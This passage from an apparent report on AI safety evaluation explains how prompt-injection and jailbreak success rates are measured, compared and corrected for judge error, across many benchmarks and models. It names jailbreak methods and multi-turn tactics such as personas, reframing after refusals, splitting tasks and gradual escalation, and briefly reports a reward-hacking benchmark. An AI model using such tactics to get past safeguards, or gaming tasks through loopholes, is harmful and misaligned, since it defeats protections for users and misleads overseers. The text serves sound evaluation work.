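The simple formula slightly overestimates the attack success rate at ten attempts and greatly overestimates it at a hundred. If each attempt had a 4.7% chance of succeeding in every scenario, almost no scenarios would withstand a hundred attempts, but more than a third did.

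The most natural explanation is that scenarios differ in difficulty. The last column of the table shows what would happen if attacks never worked in 37% of scenarios and worked 7.5% of the time in the rest. The average for one attempt would still be 4.7%, but after a hundred attempts the attacker would have succeeded in nearly all the vulnerable scenarios and none of the others. This matches the reported figures almost exactly. It doesn't prove that 37% of the scenarios were safe, since other mixtures would fit about as well, and an attack might have succeeded in some of the remaining scenarios by the thousandth attempt. Repeated attacks that are very similar would also produce a shortfall, because an agent that resists one will tend to resist the next.

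When scenarios have different probabilities *p*ᵢ, putting the average *p* into the formula always overestimates the success rate for more than one attempt. The correct prediction is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k* across scenarios, which is lower because extra vulnerability adds very little in a scenario where an attack will succeed anyway. Among models with the same one-attempt rate, the one whose weaknesses are concentrated in a few scenarios will have the lowest attack success rate after many attempts.

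The average may therefore not match the risk that any buyer faces. In the mixture above, a company whose product resembled the vulnerable scenarios would face a 7.5% risk per attempt and near-certain failure against a persistent attacker, while another company might face no risk. *LivePI*, a more recent benchmark, gives some direct evidence of such differences. It reports total attack success rates between 10.7% and 29.6% for five models, but a rate of 100% for instructions planted in a group chat.

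If an attacker adapts, the simple formula can underestimate the risk instead. Suppose the attacker's chance of success starts at 1% and doubles with each attempt as he learns, reaching 16% on the fifth. The probability of at least one success in five attempts is then 28%, but the formula with *p* = 1% predicts only 4.9%. A one-attempt rate therefore gives a rough upper limit for repeated attempts only when the set of attacks is fixed.

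### Best of 392 against one

Researchers who compare attack methods can make the same mistake. One example is the jailbreak comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues likened to a mismatched clinical trial. It concerns attacks by users rather than planted instructions, but the arithmetic is the same. Huang and colleagues had reported that their method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, a 2023 model, compared with 31% for a rival method called GCG.

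Generation Exploitation changes the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. For each request, Huang's team sampled 8 responses under each of 49 settings, for a total of 392. A scoring model chose the most promising response, and the judge decided whether it was harmful. For GCG, the team spent 500 steps optimising a string of text to add to the request, but sampled only one response. Generation Exploitation's 89% is therefore close to the rate of getting a harmful response within 392 attempts, while GCG's 31% is the rate for a single attempt.

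A request that gets a harmful response only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of getting at least one in 392 tries. With that many tries, Generation Exploitation could have beaten GCG by a wide margin even if its settings made the model no more likely to comply. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have given GCG the best of 392 of the strings it produced during its 500 steps.

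They also tested whether the sampling settings mattered by giving the same 100 requests to two sizes of Llama 2 and sampling 49 responses under each setting. The chance that a single response was harmful stayed at about 20% except at the highest levels of randomness. But the chance of at least one harmful response in 49 rose steadily with randomness.

The explanation for the Opus 4.5 figures also accounts for these seemingly contradictory results. With little randomness, the model nearly always complied with some requests and almost never with others, so trying again made little difference. With more randomness, many of the requests that had nearly always succeeded became less likely to, and more of those that had almost never succeeded gained a slight chance. The average success rate hardly changed, but far more requests would now succeed at least once in 49 attempts.

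Chouldechova and colleagues then sent each undisguised request 50 times. On Llama 2 7B Chat, at a high level of randomness, this succeeded for 83% of the 160 requests from another published study. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that study had scored 88%, also with about 50 attempts, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Still, anyone who claims that a jailbreak method works should first show that it succeeds more often than repeating the undisguised request.

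### The figures in system cards

Anthropic now reports injection rates by number of attempts. Its July 2026 figures for Opus 5 come from a newer benchmark than the one it used for Opus 4.5. According to TechFeed, the new benchmark has 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, with 1,130 attacks. Gray Swan built it with Anthropic and the British and American government AI institutes, and it replaced the older benchmark because Claude models had nearly saturated that one. Because the benchmarks differ, comparing Opus 4.5's 4.7% with Opus 5's 0.2% does not show that the risk fell by a factor of more than 20.

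The table shows the results reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). It also includes a calculated prediction for the two models that have a one-attempt rate.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Prediction from the simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 2.6% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
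| Claude Sonnet 5 | | 5.9% | |
| Muse Spark | | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 20.0% | |
| GPT-5.5 | | 20.8% | |

Both predictions are again too high, and rounding in the one-attempt rates doesn't quite explain the difference. Opus 5 looks clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, but "10 times as likely to be successfully attacked" is true only at 15 attempts. The ratio would shrink if attackers had enough attempts to break most scenarios on both models.

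Results also depend on what the agent is connected to. For Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The simple formula predicts 98% after 20 attempts, so here too some scenarios must have been very hard to break.

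Those two percentages match 11 out of 14 and 8 out of 14. If the test had only 14 scenarios, each one accounted for about seven percentage points, and a conventional 95% interval around the 78.6% would run from about 52% to 92%. Making 200 attempts at each scenario does not narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from which scenarios the evaluator included.

Digital Applied (2026) quotes success rates for attacks on coding agents of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, against an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts per scenario. The 0.41% is probably a share of attempts, since it could be a share of scenarios only if there were more than 240 of them. At that rate per attempt, the attacker could have broken anywhere from 0.41% of scenarios, if every attempt in those scenarios succeeded, to 82%, if no scenario had more than one successful attempt. The rate therefore doesn't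 show whether a determined attacker would eventually get in.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, we can be 95% confident that the true share of breakable scenarios is below about 2.3%. This limit holds only for scenarios and attackers like those in the test. On the broader benchmark, 2.0% of attacks on the same model succeeded within 15 attempts.

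Other developers may calculate their figures differently. VentureBeat contrasts Anthropic's per-attempt rate across 129 browser environments, where the attacker adapted in real time, with a score for robustness against known attacks on a single surface. A high score on the second measure shows that a developer has dealt with attacks it already knew about. Subtracting that score from 100 would not give a rate comparable to Anthropic's.

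### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

A single outside firm can avoid these differences by testing every model in the same way. Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks, covering topics such as prompt injection, manipulative design, ideological bias and excessive use of tokens, the units of text that customers pay for.

The tracker's injection rates cover nearly the whole possible range. According to iAfrica, citing TechCrunch, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time, and Anthropic's models had slightly higher rates. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model, had the worst rate at 94.3%. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had a rate of 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg.

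Fakti.bg calls these figures attack success rates and doesn't mention the 15 attacks, so a reader might conclude that 94 of every 100 planted instructions work on Nemotron. If every scenario were equally difficult, a one-attempt rate of about 17% would produce 94.3% within 15 attempts. The real one-attempt rate is probably higher because scenarios differ, but nobody can calculate it from the published figure. UA.News adds that the 15 attacks were different from each other, and varied attacks will generally find more weaknesses than one attack repeated 15 times.

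The tracker's rates may not be comparable with those in the July system card either, even though Gray Swan worked on both and both allow 15 attempts. Opus 5's 2.0% in the system card would have put it ahead of Gemini 4 Argon in the tracker. Either the tracker's ranking leaves Opus 5 out, or Gray Swan changed the attacks or settings, or Opus 5 did slightly worse the second time. A difference of 0.3 points between two models is too small to decide a purchase.

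The gap between 2.3% and 94.3% is too large to be plausibly explained by different denominators. Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones, which matters to a company that wants to run a model on its own servers. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, said such a company would want to know that the model "has reasonable alignment built in", since it can't count on the developer's safeguards. He also warned that attackers have begun to use long passages resembling code, which models treat as genuine instructions. A rate based on last year's attacks could therefore be too low.

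Another benchmark measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well on a task without doing it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 reached 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The test has 25 scenarios, so a single failure would be 4% if each scenario counted once. The 0.8% must therefore come from repeated runs or partial marks. Here again, the margin of error depends more on the number of scenarios than on the number of runs.

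Gray Swan developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models the tracker also rates. Nvidia ranked last on prompt injection, which is some evidence that the partnership didn't lead to favourable treatment, though a company that helps write a test also learns a lot about how to pass the next version.

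## How far do the results move when the prompts or settings change?

Two evaluators who count attempts the same way and use the same judge can still publish very different rates for one model if they use different prompts or settings.

### Which prompts are on the list

Some prompts in a test of harmful requests may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues audited 160 prompts from a comparison of jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues, who wrote ten for each of 16 categories of forbidden use. The adult-content prompts included the question about dating apps and a request to explain how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. When Chu's team sent the prompts without a jailbreak, attack success rates ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B. In some categories, including adult content, rates reached 80% to 94%.

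The effect is clearest in the political category, where Chu's team reported that jailbreaks worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more than 80% of the time despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. The audit judged one of the category's ten prompts a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. A model that refused only the clear violation would have an attack success rate of 90% on all ten prompts, 88% without the harmless ones, and 0% if the borderline ones were also excluded.

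More generally, let *q* be the share of prompts that are really harmless, *h* the share of those that the model answers, and α its true rate on the harmful ones. The observed rate is then

*qh* + (1 − *q*)α.

If 30% of the prompts in a safety test are harmless, a model that answers all of those and 5% of the harmful ones answers 33.5% of the prompts overall. A model that answers half of the harmless prompts and 15% of the harmful ones answers only 25.5% overall. The second model looks safer, although it is three times as likely to answer a harmful prompt. Adding more prompts with the same share of harmless ones would make the overall rates more precise but would not correct the ranking.

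The models in Chu's comparison are from 2023, and the problem is arguably worse for current models because their failure rates are so low. If a model is recorded as failing on 3% of the prompts in a list, and 2% of the prompts are harmless questions that it rightly answers, then two thirds of its failures were recorded by mistake.

### Plain requests and disguised ones

A model that refuses a plainly worded harmful request may comply when the user disguises it. The few models that Kaiyom and colleagues tested on both plain and disguised requests in 2024 scored 25.9% worse on average on the disguised ones.

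MLCommons has since built a benchmark around this comparison. For version 0.5, described in *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) sent 1,200 of AILuminate's public prompts to 39 open-weight text models. They then rewrote every prompt using each of a set of publicly known jailbreak tactics, such as role-play, misdirection and translation, and sent the rewritten versions to the same models. One judge marked both sets of responses.

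Under attack, the share of acceptable responses fell by an average of 19.81 percentage points, from 79.89% to 60.07%, so the share of violating responses roughly doubled. Every model scored worse. The judge made many mistakes on both acceptable and violating responses, so the direction of the change is more informative than the two levels. Under MLCommons' grading rule, 29 models dropped one grade, six dropped two (five of them from Good to Poor), and only four kept the same grade.

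The average fall in score depends on which tactics the benchmark includes. The two strongest tactics lowered scores a great deal and the weakest hardly at all, but the average weights them all equally. Suppose a benchmark has 19 tactics, two of which lower a model's score by 60 points and the others by 15. The average fall is about 20 points. Removing ten of the weaker tactics would raise it to 25, and an attacker who knew which tactics worked best would lower the score by 60. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend critically on the choice of tactics, and they want the tactics to represent how people attack systems in practice.

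A tactic that defeats one model can also be useless against another. All but one of the tactics lowered at least one model's score by more than 30 points. But according to the published chart, all but one also raised at least one model's score, perhaps because the rewritten prompts confused it. The contrast was greatest in a smaller trial with five models that accept images, where one tactic produced a violating response every time on one model and never on another. A second tactic lowered all five scores by between 3% and 20%. An evaluator who used only the first tactic would have reported one model as perfectly safe and another as completely unsafe.

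The attacks also narrowed the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring hazards from about 30 points to 13. Without attacks, the models scored highest on hate (88.90%) and lowest on sexual content (59.28%). Under attack, the hate score fell by 25.71 points and the sexual content score by only 6.41. A good score on plain requests about a subject is therefore weak evidence that a model resists disguised requests about it.

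Nobody can use version 0.5 to choose a model, because MLCommons withheld the models' names. The team also skipped any model that didn't run properly, so the 39 models are not a careful sample even of open-weight models. According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, version 1.0 was due with public leaderboards in the first quarter of 2026, but in mid-2026 MLCommons still listed version 0.5 as a draft.

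### One message or a whole conversation

Attackers can spread an attack over several messages. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, tested defences that automated, single-message attacks had beaten less than 10% of the time. People who attacked the same kinds of defences over several messages succeeded more than 70% of the time. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a longer conversation, because the attackers were also people instead of programs.

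Cisco, which sells networking and security products, has tested newer models with both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) reported that multi-turn attacks succeeded 2 to 10 times as often as single-turn attacks on eight open-weight models. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) then tested 15 closed models, counting one twice because they ran it with reasoning on and off.

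Each model received the same 2,006 single-turn prompts. The multi-turn test consisted of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations across all the models. It used five main strategies: adopting a persona, creating ambiguity about the context, reframing a request after a refusal, splitting a task into innocent-looking parts, and escalating gradually. The table gives the success rates for some of the models. The single-turn figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from SC Media.

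| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning differ by only a tenth of a point on single-turn attacks. On multi-turn attacks they are 80 points apart, with the lowest and highest rates in the study. A buyer who saw only the single-turn results would have had no reason to prefer either model.

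All three of Amazon's Nova models had lower rates in conversations than on single prompts. They are exceptions to the claim in Cisco's summary that the pattern from the open-weight study also holds in closed models, though it does hold for most of them. You can't estimate a multi-turn rate by multiplying the single-turn rate by a standard factor, since the factor would be about 9 for GPT-5.4 and about a quarter for Nova 2 Lite.

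It is also unclear how much of each difference comes from the length of the conversation, because the two tests don't seem to contain the same requests. The single-turn prompts with the highest success rates concerned hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the conversations covered subjects such as murder, bomb threats and extracting a system prompt. Subject matter made a large difference even among multi-turn attacks, which succeeded 61.33% of the time across the 15 models when they concerned murder and 3.70% when they concerned bomb threats. If Amazon trained its models hardest on the subjects in the conversations, that could explain the Nova results. To isolate the effect of length, Cisco would have to give each model the same requests both as a single prompt and as a conversation.

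The levels of the rates need similar caution. Cisco's team deliberately included prompts that had worked well before, and Conley and Chang say that the rates don't estimate how common such failures are in the world. The team tested models without the system prompts and filters that a product would add. However, in their introduction to Cisco's public leaderboard, Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley note that some cloud providers apply filters that a tester can't switch off, so a few rates may reflect both the model and a filter.

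That leaderboard weights a model's resistance to single-turn and multi-turn attacks equally, and grades any score of 85 or more as Excellent. With the rates in the study, GPT-5.4 would score about 86 and be graded Excellent, even though a quarter of the multi-turn attacks on it succeeded.

Cisco has a commercial interest in these results. It concludes that protection has to move outside the model, and says that the findings are meant to inform its product Cisco AI Defense, which offers such protection. Its case for testing conversations is still strong, and its report includes the results for the Nova models, which weaken its headline.

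### Settings, wording, language and date

Turning on reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, had the largest effect of any single setting in the study. It reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.30% to 43.47%, and of single-turn attacks from 34.15% to 23.98%. On Cisco's leaderboard formula, this would raise the model's score from about 39 (Poor) to about 66 (Fair). A company might well turn reasoning off to save time or money without knowing that this could affect safety. However, the result concerns one model and doesn't show that reasoning helps others.

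A system prompt can also change the results. Anthropic's claude.ai prompt reduced Claude Opus 5's share of harmful responses from 3.66% to 1.46%, a 60% cut. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang said that added protections "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it". That is probably right, but a buyer still needs to measure how much they reduce risk in the finished product.

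In the Llama 2 experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's responses, had little effect on the one-attempt success rate except at the highest settings. Newer models may not behave the same way.

Changes in wording that look minor may still matter. Conley and Chang compared ways of rewriting single prompts, and the one they call "soft paraphrase" had the second-highest success rate, 29.21%. They rank it only against other rewritings, not against the original requests, so the figure doesn't show how much the paraphrasing added.

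Evaluators also disagree about whether a change of language is an attack. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark includes translating a harmful English prompt as one way to get past a model's defences. For a Hausa speaker, though, writing in Hausa is ordinary use. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* describes a benchmark published in July 2026 by the GSMA, an association of mobile operators, and the data-science platform Zindi. Its tests came from more than 42,000 attempts by 320 participants to make a model misbehave, and a third of the tests are in Swahili.

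tech.africa claims that safeguards routinely collapse in languages with little training data. The benchmark can't yet confirm this, because its publishers gave no results for any model. Even when results arrive, an evaluator couldn't simply set them beside an English rate. The 4,216 tests are those that survived a selection process, so the English tests would have to go through a similar one.

An average over languages can hide a low score in one of them. Opus 5's 96.34% covers seven languages. If each had the same number of prompts, six languages at 98% and a seventh at 86.4% would produce that average. MLCommons intends to treat each language as a separate benchmark, which would avoid this problem.

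Finally, the same test can give a different result a month later, as SecureBio's biology prompts did for one Anthropic model. An evaluator can narrow down the cause by also running a downloaded open-weight model, whose weights can't change, each time. If its result changes too, the cause is probably the test or how the evaluator ran it. If only the result for the developer's model changes, the developer has probably updated the model or its filters.

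### How much of a difference could be chance

Some differences would appear even if nothing had changed, because the evaluator has only a sample of possible attacks. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent trials, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For the difference between two models, the corresponding margin is

1.96 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂).

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are a useful pair to try this on because GPT-5.4 did better on single-turn attacks and Opus 4.6 did better on multi-turn ones. Each model was tested on 2,006 single-turn prompts. Dividing the multi-turn totals evenly gives about 466 attacks in 97 conversations per model. The published rates are consistent with that split, since 115 successes in 466 attacks is 24.68% and 76 in 469 is 16.20%.

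| GPT-5.4's rate minus Opus 4.6's | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn, 2,006 prompts each | −0.9 | −1.9 to 0.2 |
| Multi-turn, 466 independent attacks each | 8.5 | 3.3 to 13.6 |
| Multi-turn, 97 independent conversations each | 8.5 | −2.8 to 19.8 |

The single-turn interval includes zero, so on this calculation GPT-5.4's lead could be due to chance. But the formula is meant for models tested on separate samples of prompts, and these two models received the same prompts. Significance therefore depends on how many prompts succeeded against one model but not the other. About 55 prompts succeeded against GPT-5.4 and 72 against Opus 4.6. If around 25 or more of them succeeded against both, the difference would be statistically significant. Cisco could easily check this from its prompt-by-prompt results, but the two percentages alone aren't enough to check it.

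The multi-turn result depends on whether attacks in the same conversation count as independent trials. Each conversation contains 4.8 attacks on average. If their outcomes are independent, there are 466 trials and Opus 4.6 is clearly ahead. If all the attacks in a conversation succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 97 trials, and the interval for the difference includes zero.

The truth probably lies in between. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two attacks in the same conversation, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they always agree. With *n* attacks in total and *m* per conversation, the effective number of trials is roughly *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). The difference between the models stops being statistically significant when ρ exceeds about 0.45, at which point the 466 attacks are equivalent to about 172 independent ones. A correlation that high is plausible,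 because attacks in the same conversation share a context and probably a subject. Only Cisco can calculate the actual correlation.

Conley and Chang use the simple formula, treating every attack as a separate trial, and warn that this may understate the uncertainty. They also propose holding back a new release if its rate rises by more than 3 points on any of the most successful kinds of attack or content. They chose 3 points because it is larger than the widest single-turn margin in the study, 2.11 points, but that margin is for one model's rate on all 2,006 prompts. The margin for the difference between two releases is nearly 3 points even on the full set, if the formula treats the releases as separate samples. A single kind of attack has fewer prompts. With 100 prompts and a rate near 30%, the margin for the difference would be about 13 points, so the rule would often hold back releases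 that were no worse than before.

### Differences that remain

The largest gaps in Cisco's study are far too big to be chance, even if we count only 97 independent trials per model. On that count, Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning is 80 points (±8) worse than Nova 2 Lite, Gemini 3 Pro is 49 points (±12) worse than GPT-5.4, and turning on Grok's reasoning improves its result by 45 points (±12). But the eight models with the lowest multi-turn rates, from Nova 2 Lite's 7.89% to Opus 4.6's 16.20%, are too close together to rank.

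The choice of multi-turn strategy doesn't explain the large gaps between models either. Averaged over the models, success rates ranged only from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for personas. Within each strategy, the best and worst models were at least 79 percentage points apart, and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning did badly on all five.

FAR.AI's leaderboard provides a check with different attacks and newer models. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the organisation combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 guided by experts. It ran every attack against each of four models and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons.

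| Model | Found by random search | Found with expert guidance | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

Expert guidance increased the number of successful attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly thirteenfold, with half as many attempts. The models ranked in the same order under both methods. This is good evidence that the gap between the top two rows and the bottom two doesn't depend on how FAR.AI searched. The test can't distinguish Claude Fable 5 from GPT-5.6 Sol. It may still be possible to jailbreak both models despite their zeros, since FAR.AI used attack techniques that were already public.

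In both studies, the models from xAI and Google were the easiest to break, apart from the Nova models on single prompts, and most of those from Anthropic and OpenAI were much harder. This agreement is some evidence of a real difference, because the two teams used different attacks, criteria for success and versions of the models. The pattern may not hold for later models or other kinds of attack. In Gray Swan's December 2026 results, a jailbreak seeking help with chemical weapons still worked more often on Google's Gemini 4 Neon than on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest prompt-injection rate of any model in the tracker.

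## How far do the results depend on the grader and the pass mark?

In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models grade the same 900 responses to jailbreak prompts under the same written rubric. The responses came from Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model. Llama 3.1 8B graded 1.0% of the responses as complying with the request, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b graded 24.8% as complying.

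### Kinds of judge

The simplest grader is a keyword rule. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), early jailbreak researchers counted an attack as successful if the response didn't begin with a phrase from a list of refusals. This rule takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same response. But it counts a rambling, useless response as a success, and it misses a response that apologises first and then gives the instructions.

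A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned to sort responses. HarmBench's classifier, for example, takes a description of a harmful behaviour and a response, and labels whether the response is an instance of that behaviour. Classifiers built to detect toxic language are a poor substitute because they can miss a polite explanation of how to commit a crime and can flag a rude response that gives no harmful help.

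Evaluators can also have a general-purpose language model grade responses using a rubric, a set of written grading instructions. Some rubrics call for a single verdict. StrongREJECT first checks whether the tested model refused and, if it didn't, rates how specific and convincing the response was. JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.

People can also grade responses, but they are slow and expensive, and they don't always agree. When two of Bin Safi's volunteers graded the same responses using six labels, they chose the same label 85% of the time for one model and 79% for another.

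For agents, a program can grade the result by checking the state of the test environment, as in AgentDojo. This works well for detecting whether a bank transfer was made but is no use for deciding whether a paragraph about poisons is dangerous.

Mu compared six automated judges on two sets of responses that people had already labelled, using the same underlying model for the five judges that needed one. JADES did best, matching the human labels on 92.3% of 400 responses in one set and 95.2% of 330 in the other. The team that developed JADES also produced the first set, so the judge and the labels may be based on the same assumptions about what counts as a success. The judge from JailbreakBench, which gives a single verdict, matched the labels on 85.5% of the second set. But a judge that called every attack a failure would have matched 77.9%, because only 73 of the 330 responses were successful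 jailbreaks. About a third of the responses that JailbreakBench's judge marked as successes were labelled failures by people.

A judge can agree with the reference judge on most responses and still miss every case of compliance. Bin Safi also collected 900 responses from Google's Gemma 3 12B, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reference judge. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the reference on 78.0% of these responses, mostly because both recognised the refusals. But the reference found 128 cases of compliance and Llama 3.1 8B found none, labelling 96 of them evasive and 32 refusals. Two other small judges made similar mistakes, especially when the harmful content came in a story or a historical account, which they apparently treated as evasion. Bin Safi proposes publishing the number of responses given each label. Anyone who saw 180 responses labelled evasive and none labelled compliant would know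 to read some of the 180.

A smaller pilot in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) had the same problem. The judge agreed with the human labels on 72.2% of the items but identified none of the 11 that carried a risk label. Giving every item the most common label would have matched the human labels on 79.6%.

### What a judge's errors do to a rate

Two numbers describe the errors of a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly harmful responses that it labels harmful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly harmless ones that it labels harmful. Suppose a share α of a model's responses is truly harmful. The judge flags TPR·α of all responses correctly. The other 1 − α are harmless, and it flags FPR·(1 − α) of all responses by mistake. The expected attack success rate is the sum:

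E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally safe models can get different scores. Both give harmful responses half the time. On the first model's responses, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, so the expected rate is 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. On the second model's responses, it has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, so the expected rate is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. The judge classifies 80% of responses correctly in both cases, so an evaluator who checked only its accuracy would see no reason to distrust the comparison.

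Judges make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a team's finding that judges often marked a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1, a 2023 model, as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Errors can also depend on the attack. Some attacks add gibberish to a prompt, and if the model gives a confused response, a judge may mistake it for compliance.

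The judge's errors distort the measured rate most when the true rate is low. For example, a judge might flag 90% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones. If a model gives harmful responses 1% of the time, then 100 out of 10,000 responses are harmful, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The measured rate is 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate, and only about 15% of the flagged responses are harmful.

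A second model with a true rate of 2% would have a measured rate of 6.70%. It is twice as likely as the first model to give a harmful response, but its measured rate is only about 15% higher. With the same judge, a model with a true rate of 50% would have a measured rate of 47.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that, in general, a judge's errors push low rates up and high rates down. For this judge, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of one third.

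Better judges reduce the problem but don't remove it. Mu's figures for JADES on the second set of responses imply a TPR of about 92% and an FPR of 3.9%. At those rates, a true rate of 1% would be measured as 4.8%. However, that set contains no refusals, which are usually the easiest responses to grade, so a judge should produce fewer false positives on a model that plainly refuses most requests.

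A low published rate is some evidence that the grader rarely flags harmless responses. If a grader is better than guessing, the expected rate can't be lower than its false positive rate, even for a model that never does anything harmful. Claude Opus 5's rate of 3.66% therefore suggests that the grader wrongly flagged no more than about 4% of its harmless responses. The rate alone doesn't show how many of the flagged responses were harmful, though Anthropic's account of the failures suggests that many were.

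### Correcting the rate

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

In the example above, this gives (0.0585 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, which is the true rate. To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of responses, including some that the judge marked as harmless. The sample should come from the same model and the same attacks, because the error rates may differ for other models and attacks.

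*SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for models that take audio input, gives the counts needed for this correction. People labelled 186 of 500 responses unsafe. The judge flagged 183 of those, and also 43 of the 314 that people considered safe, so its TPR was 98.4% and its FPR was 13.7%. The judge's raw unsafe rate was 45.2%, compared with 37.2% from the human labels. Applying the correction to these 500 responses automatically recovers the human figure, because the error rates come from the same labels, but the correction becomes useful for responses that nobody has labelled.

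The paper argues that because its judge overstates risk, it also understates how much the defence helps. That follows if the judge makes the same errors with and without the defence, because the measured improvement would then be the true improvement multiplied by TPR − FPR, or about 0.85. But a defence can change how a model phrases its refusals. If the new phrasing led to fewer false alarms, the measured improvement would be too large.

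When the failure rate is low, the correction needs a lot of labels. Suppose the measured rate is 5.85% and the evaluator estimates the FPR at 4% when it is really 5%. The corrected rate would be 2.2%, more than double the true 1%. An estimate of 6% would give a corrected rate below zero. To estimate an FPR of about 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the evaluator would need people to label roughly 1,800 harmless responses. For a model with a very low failure rate, it may take less work to have people read everything the judge flags and a sample of what it passes.

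*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the formula in reverse, to turn a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate the judge measures. For a buyer who would accept a true rate of up to 1%, the limit on the example judge's measured rate is 5.85%. Judge bias can also distort tests for differences. In simulations reported in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), tests on raw judge scores found false differences far too often under several kinds of judge bias. Tests that corrected the scores with some human labels kept the false positive rate near the intended 5%.

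### Judges of jailbroken responses

Developers usually validate a judge on a fixed set of ordinary harmful and harmless responses, and generally report very high agreement with people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that this agreement is weak evidence of how well judges perform on responses to attacks.

The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench and used five methods to attack four open-weight models, ranging from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen3 32B. The methods were:

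- direct requests, sampled repeatedly
- GCG, which optimises a string of text added to the request
- a version of GCG that also uses a judge's scores as feedback
- PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt
- Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to the prompt and tries up to 10,000 times.

People graded 6,642 of the responses on a scale from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a grade of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers graded 2,370 themselves and used the labelling service Labelbox for the rest.

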